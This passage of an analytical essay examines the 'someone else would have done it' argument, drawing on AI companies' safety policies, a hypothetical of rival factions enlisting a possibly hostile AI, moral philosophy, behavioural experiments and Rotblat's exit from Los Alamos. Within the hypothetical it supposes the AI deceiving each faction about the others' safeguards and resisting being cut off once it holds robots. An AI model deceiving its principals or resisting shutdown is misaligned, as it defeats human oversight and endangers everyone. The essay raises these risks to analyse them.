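Another commenter objected to treating political will as outside the company's control. If the leaders of AI companies told the public that a pause was possible and desirable, there might be more support for one. A's minister makes a similar mistake about C's acceptance.

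Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 but came to a more positive one. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main worries are that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that Anthropic weakened its promise about future safeguards but did not lower any already in place.

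### What Anthropic did when it reached its threshold

Nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold for automated AI research under the new rules, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A company can meet the threshold by observing or expecting AI progress at double the normal rate, if AI's own work plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

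Outside reviewers had found the question just as difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

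These people had access to confidential data and were judging a company that wanted the review. Someone judging a competitor would have far less information, and A's spies would have even less when judging C.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It would have to delay if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, which is hard to get when several companies release comparable models. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

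Yet on 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei was prepared to extend the training delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

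Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it still chose a partial pause without waiting for its competitors. That counts against the most cynical reading of version 3. But the training delay probably slows Anthropic very little, so the company has not yet shown that it would accept a delay that might put its lead at risk.

### Two ways for standards to fall

Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow way that comparisons with competitors could erode safety. In the fast one, one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

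Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%. If one of them drops its safeguards and its own risk rises to 5%, the total becomes 13.2%. If the other nine do the same, it becomes 40.1%. The nine together added about 27 points, compared with less than 4 from the first company, but each of them could say that it had added less than 4 points to a risk that was already high.

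Risk can also build slowly, as companies make small changes at different times and each change looks acceptable compared with the situation just before it. Ten changes that each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe produce a combined chance of 9.6%, and fifty produce 39.5%. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That requires someone to track the total, which no single company has much reason to do.

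Both processes could happen among factions that enlist the same AI. Suppose faction A plans to keep the AI on a disconnected network, then hears that faction C has connected its missiles to the AI. If A takes C's conduct as the baseline, isolating the AI seems to make the world hardly any safer while putting A at a disadvantage. So A connects the AI too, and faction D does the same after seeing what A and C did.

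C may not have connected anything. A company can read a competitor's published policy and test its model, but A might learn about C's safeguards mainly from the AI. The AI could tell each company that the other had been generous, which would produce the same downward spiral as between the two companies that underestimated each other.

The slow version can happen without anyone lying. Ten governments might each give the AI a minor task that carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each might reasonably call its own contribution small. If these risks were independent, the total would be 9.6%, but it would be somewhat lower because the governments are all dealing with the same AI. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the AI is hostile, and a hostile AI has an independent 10% chance of succeeding through each government, the total is 6.5%. That is still more than six times the 1% each government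 sees when it considers only its own deal.

A single government can also do this to itself. A's leaders might let the AI schedule supply convoys, then read intelligence reports, then aim drones, comparing each request only with what they had already granted. To avoid this, they could borrow from Anthropic's rules and require anyone who relies on C's behaviour to present evidence about C, state the absolute risk and report what A has done to persuade C to refuse. A separate body would then have to approve the decision. Before the first deal, the leaders could also record how likely a catastrophe seemed when nobody had enlisted the AI, and measure every later request against that figure. If each request added an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, they would then see the tenth as part of a 9.6% increase instead of as one more 1%.

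## Does "someone else would have accepted" justify accepting, or only excuse it?

Suppose A accepts, the AI causes a catastrophe, and a surviving minister proves that C would have accepted if A had refused. The minister could offer this as a *justification*, a reason why accepting was not wrong, or as an *excuse*, which admits that accepting was wrong but gives a reason to blame the minister less. Acting under threat and not knowing the facts are examples of excuses.

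C's willingness is a poor excuse because it put no pressure on A. B's bombs did, but they would count in the minister's favour even if C had never existed. So if C's willingness helps the minister's case, it is mostly as a justification. People also use "excuse" to mean a *rationalisation*, an argument that someone adopts because it supports what they already wanted to do. A rationalisation can still be a sound argument, so the minister's motive for believing it doesn't settle whether it is sound.

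### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams published a well-known case of this kind in 1973. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the job won't go away if George refuses it. In Williams's original text, he adds that it would go to someone without George's scruples, who would probably push the research faster.

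So if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone who would do more harm than he would. A *consequentialist*, who judges acts by their results, seems bound to tell him to take the job.

Williams thought this left something out. People have what he called projects and commitments, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* explains as things they want to happen or want to do. A parent, for example, is committed to caring for their own child, not just to children being cared for by somebody. If George has to give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else is keener on them, it hardly guides his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* treats this concern with integrity as one of two commitments behind all of Williams's work.

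Consequentialists can reply by counting more results, such as George being miserable in the job or other chemists following his example. They can also accept that George should take the job. If he would slow the research down, refusing spares him from taking part, but the weapons will kill people he could have saved. The philosopher Jonathan Glover worried that refusals like this show too much concern with one's own virtue.

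That worry is serious in A's case. With the numbers most favourable to accepting, refusing meant about 2 billion more expected deaths, and it is hard to believe that anyone's integrity is worth that much. But George would have more control than A after accepting, because he could do the job slowly. A would hand over a data centre and then have to hope that its safeguards worked.

Governments use George's argument too. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British minister, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries would happily take Britain's place, with fewer scruples. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, cite this as an example and suspect that claims about the good done by taking part are often mere excuses. Evidence that other countries have arms to sell supports Johnson's claim that they would replace Britain,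 but not his claim that they would care less about how the buyer used the weapons.

### When several parties cause the same harm

In the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. Nobody would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as they did after the first raid. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if the share is too small to notice.

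This is a good answer to someone who says their contribution is tiny. A's minister makes a different argument. A guarded data centre is a large contribution, but C could provide one if A refused.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a closer case in its chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of each act separately. An act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, as the two shots do.

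Parfit limited blame to the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders would not be blamed. In the three-faction game, the AI needs two allies and gets three, so any two of A, C and D could have prevented the catastrophe by refusing. All three therefore belong to such a group, even though none could have changed the outcome alone.

Parfit accepted some reasoning about replacements. In another of his cases, four people are needed to save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. If one of the four leaves to save ten other people single-handedly, the fifth takes over and the miners still get out. Parfit thought that person should leave. In that case everyone acting together gets the best possible result, with 110 people saved, whereas A, C and D get the worst possible result if they all accept.

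The two shooters are a good match for A and C only if both governments accept. If A's acceptance keeps the AI away from C, then C is like a shooter who never fired, and A would be defending itself by pointing to something C never did. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping the energy company Enron hide its losses, rejected this defence in his own case. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that relying on this would be like saying murder is fine if someone else would have done it.

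In "How you can help, without making a difference" (2017), the philosopher Julia Nefsky objects to Parfit that calling an act part of a harmful set does not explain why someone should refrain from it if refraining would do no good. She argues that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference, as long as the result could still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. On this view, A's refusal can help prevent a catastrophe while C and D are still undecided, but not once both have accepted for good. In that case, Nefsky's argument gives A no reason to refuse.

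This fits the calculation quite well, because a substitute is almost never certain. Parfit also listed ignoring small chances among his five mistakes. Suppose that alliances with A and C each carry a 25% risk, that only one of them can have the AI, and that the AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe alone. If C is 95% likely to replace A, refusing lowers the total risk by only 1.1 percentage points. But if the catastrophe killed everyone, that is still about 90 million expected deaths, which is a lot to weigh against losing a war.

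Courts have faced the same problem. They usually test whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened *but for* what that person did. In their brief on AI companies, Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had provided protection, because preventing the disease would have required protection at four of the five mines. If courts applied the but-for test strictly, nobody would be liable, so in some jurisdictions they drop the test and hold every company liable.

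Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims. The case would be stronger against a company that had recognised a risk and protected against it, then weakened the protection because of a competitor. Such a company could not call the harm unforeseeable, and neither could A's leaders, who suspected the AI from the start. The parallel is limited, though, because all five mines did expose the worker, whereas C might never enlist the AI. Courts also decide who should pay after the harm is done, and a rule that makes everyone pay can be a good one even if no single company could have prevented the harm.

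C's willingness to accept could therefore justify A's acceptance if A had good evidence that taking C's place would lower the total risk, and had seriously tried to get C to refuse too. Otherwise A would need another reason to take part. Saving its citizens from B is a real reason, but it has to outweigh any risk A's acceptance adds.

### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Falk and colleagues tested the argument in Bonn by offering 252 people, mainly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy young mouse. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Then 124 of them each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Group members chose without knowing what the others would do.

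Among those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did. That difference of about 13 points had a huge effect on the mice, because 46% died in the first condition and every single one died in the second. (They were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, which participants learned only afterwards.)

People in the groups were much more likely to take the money if they thought their own choice was unlikely to matter. About 41% of people refused, so the chance that all seven other members of a group would refuse was roughly 0.2%. Half of the participants had put it above 10%, so the replacement argument was stronger than most of them realised. Nearly everyone who took the money had good reason to think it made no difference, yet together they killed all the mice. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of these people would have had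 eight mice killed for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone.

Of the people who were certain their choice would not matter, 17.9% still turned down the money, much as Williams might have wanted George to turn down the job.

Falk and colleagues found the same result when they replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could keep €10 or give it up so that €15 went to the charity. In groups of eight, the combined €120 donation went ahead only if all eight members gave up their money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the €10, compared with 58.3% in the groups, and no group's donation went ahead. After the groups learned this and chose again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. It barely changed among people who decided alone twice.

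In another version, 240 people chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. About 95% kept the money if someone before them had already destroyed the donation, compared with about a third if nobody had. Among the people who went first, the share who kept the money rose from 43.3% in the first round to 76.7% in the second. This suggests that A would find it very hard to refuse after seeing C accept, and that a failed attempt at joint refusal could make the next attempt harder.

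Social norms may weaken the influence of the argument that someone else would have done the same thing. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments on whether people act more selfishly when another participant could take the selfish action in their place. A 2017 version of the paper reports that participants were more inclined to do so when no social norm condemned the action, but not when one did. The published version is more cautious, and calls the data consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the argument's influence.

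The evidence on norms is mixed. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) cites another market experiment in which people agreed with a norm against using the argument and then broke it. Danzer and Holzmann also surveyed 2,369 people in Germany, who made choices such as whether to take a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. A random fifth of participants had one of their choices carried out, as either a payment to them or a donation to cut emissions.

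Reading that someone else might take the flight if they didn't made participants 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who received no such message. The effect was similar but less certain for a cheap T-shirt, and Danzer and Holzmann found no clear effect for apples from New Zealand. The message also raised people's estimates of how many others would fly, by 3.7 points. These preliminary results suggest that hearing the replacement argument can make substitutes seem more common.

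Other participants read that if they did not take the flight, the seat might stay empty. This message worked better, raising the share who chose to fly by 12.1 points. The two messages rely on opposite predictions about whether someone else would take the seat. A minister could likewise argue on Monday that C will certainly accept and on Tuesday that the AI's help would go to waste if A refused, but a minister who used both arguments would probably not be basing the decision on either.

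An earlier finding in this field gives reason for caution. In 2013, Falk and Szech published an experiment that seemed to show that trading in markets erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but additional tests showed that the cause was repeated play, not the market. Repetition can't explain the charity result in the same way, because groups and individuals already differed in the first round.

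All of these experiments are very different from A's decision. Someone who would let a mouse die for €10 might be far more careful when humanity is at risk, but a government at war has much more to gain than €10. The experiments are better evidence that people find the argument persuasive than of how many governments would act on it.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, a reason for doing dangerous work depended on a rival and then disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat began research on a bomb in Britain in 1939. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, the idea of the weapon horrified him, but he was more afraid that Germany would get one first. He moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944.

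Rotblat wanted an Allied bomb to deter a German one, not to replace it, so his isn't quite the replacement argument. But his reason depended on what a rival would do, just as the minister's depends on C.

His reason soon became weaker. In Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*

In a 1985 memoir, Joseph Rotblat recalls thinking that if the Americans were taking so long to build the bomb, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) quotes him as saying he stayed anyway because he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The 2013 paper describes him as the only scientist who walked out.

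Fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of the others too. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

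The scientists' decision to stay does not prove that their fear of a German bomb had been a rationalisation. Shortening the war with Japan was a new reason to stay, and possibly a good one. Curiosity and career concerns are more worrying, because hardly anyone would have accepted them as grounds for starting the project. An alliance with the AI would create similar motives. After a year, A would have generals who relied on the AI's weapons and engineers who had built their careers on working with it.

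Rotblat's account of his departure may be too simple. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were far more complicated than the moralistic version Rotblat wrote 40 years later, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* also finds that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his story. So the case is better evidence that work can continue after the reason for it has lapsed than of exactly what Rotblat was thinking.

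### How A's leaders could bend the calculation

A's leaders could get the answer they wanted without lying. Suppose the honest estimates are a 10% chance that the AI causes a catastrophe alone and a 25% risk from each alliance. C is 40% likely to accept if A refuses and 70% likely if A accepts, because C would then fear A. Both countries can accept, and the risks of the two alliances are independent. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

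| Change to the estimate | Risk if A accepts | Risk if A refuses | Reduction from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 19.0% | 25.3 points |
| Ignore the effect of A's acceptance on C | 39.3% | 19.0% | 20.3 points |
| Assume that only one side can have the AI | 32.5% | 19.0% | 13.5 points |
| Raise C's chance of accepting from 40% to 80% | 32.5% | 28.0% | 4.5 points |
| Take as the baseline a world where C already has the AI | 32.5% | 32.5% | 0 points |

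Someone could defend each change. C's reaction to A is hard to predict, so it seems reasonable to leave it out. The AI has promised to work only for A. C does have a quarrel with B, and planning for the worst sounds prudent. By the last row, refusing appears to achieve nothing. If the leaders then raise their estimate of the danger from C's alliance from 25% to 35%, refusing appears to raise the total risk by 9 points.

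The last row is easiest to reach after A has accepted, because A's leaders can then choose whichever baseline makes their decision look harmless. They may never be proved wrong, because if A does keep the AI away from C, nobody will find out what C would have done.

There is some evidence that people think worse of others when they gain from doing so. In Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*

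In a repeat of an earlier experiment, some players could take tokens from a partner. The partner had separately chosen whether to accept a side payment that made both players' tokens worth less. Players who could take up to eight tokens were 22.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment than players who could take only two. The partners did not know how many tokens anyone could take, so the limit could not have affected their choice.

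The result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the original experiment had found a larger effect. Ahumada and colleagues also found no clear distortion in players' beliefs about the partners as a whole. This fits the charity experiment, in which Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders for accurate guesses and got much the same estimates as the participants had given. People may judge strangers in general fairly well and still be unfair to the one person whose guilt would suit them. A's leaders could likewise have sensible views about how governments behave and still be wrong about C.

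They could also avoid finding out. Ahumada and colleagues gave 213 people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a children's hospital, and $5 for each. Only 17% took the $6. When people could see the hospital's amount only by clicking a button, which was free, 55% took the $6 in cases where that left the hospital with $1. This closely matched the original experiment's result and is the best evidence here that people protect an excuse. For A, the equivalent of not clicking would be never asking C whether it would refuse if A did.

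### Checks that A could use

A minister who badly wants the AI's help may still be right about C, but that motive is a reason to check their estimate of C before relying on it.

A's leaders could start by writing down what evidence about substitutes would change their decision. Suppose they have good evidence that only one side can have the AI, and they use the earlier danger figures of 20% for A's alliance and 30% for C's. They would write that accepting reduces the risk only if C is more than two thirds likely to replace A, and agree to refuse if their estimate is lower.

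Two teams then estimate the chance that C would accept. One works for the minister and knows what the minister is hoping for. The other gets the intelligence files on C and a description of the deal, but isn't told that A has received an offer. It first estimates how often governments in C's position would accept, then considers C itself. The minister's team says 80% and the other team says 55%.

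The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as the minister's team knowing something that is not in the files. If so, they can add it and ask the other team to try again. If the estimate stays at 55%, refusing lowers the total risk by about 3 points, and A should refuse under its own rule.

The minister now argues that C's alliance would carry a 40% risk, not 30%. That would lower the threshold from two thirds to one half, and A could accept after all. The new figure might be correct, but nobody questioned the old one until it ruled out accepting. The leaders should keep the old threshold unless they have learned something new about C's safeguards since they wrote down the 30% figure.

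Suppose instead that both teams had put the chance of a substitute at 80%, and A accepted. A year later C's government falls, and its successor dismantles the data centre. No other country is a likely host, so the chance drops to 5%. If A had the choice again, the total risk would be 28% with the alliance and about 11% without it. Leaders who accepted only to keep the AI away from C should now want to end the alliance. If they would rather keep the alliance because they are winning the war, they need to defend it for that reason, as the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos should have done.

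Ending the alliance might not bring the risk down to 11%, because by then the AI could have a year's worth of robots and a good reason to resist. A might have no safe way out, unlike Rotblat, who was able to leave by ship even after army intelligence had falsely accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. A's leaders should therefore decide before accepting how they would cut the AI off, and test whether they could. If they couldn't, accepting would be permanent, and C's willingness to accept this year is a weak reason to make a permanent decision.

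They could also publish their reasoning, as OpenAI promises to do if it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor. This would let C correct A if each was preparing to accept only because it expected the other to. Publishing might also influence people who already had doubts. Los Alamos security did not let Rotblat tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn from his departure that he had acted on them.

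If A published everything during the war, B might bomb the data centre before the AI moved in. A could leave out the location and military details and still publish its estimate of C's chance of accepting, the evidence for it and the conditions for ending the alliance. If even that revealed too much, A could give the full document to a neutral government before accepting, with permission to release it after the war. A's leaders could not then choose a more flattering baseline later.
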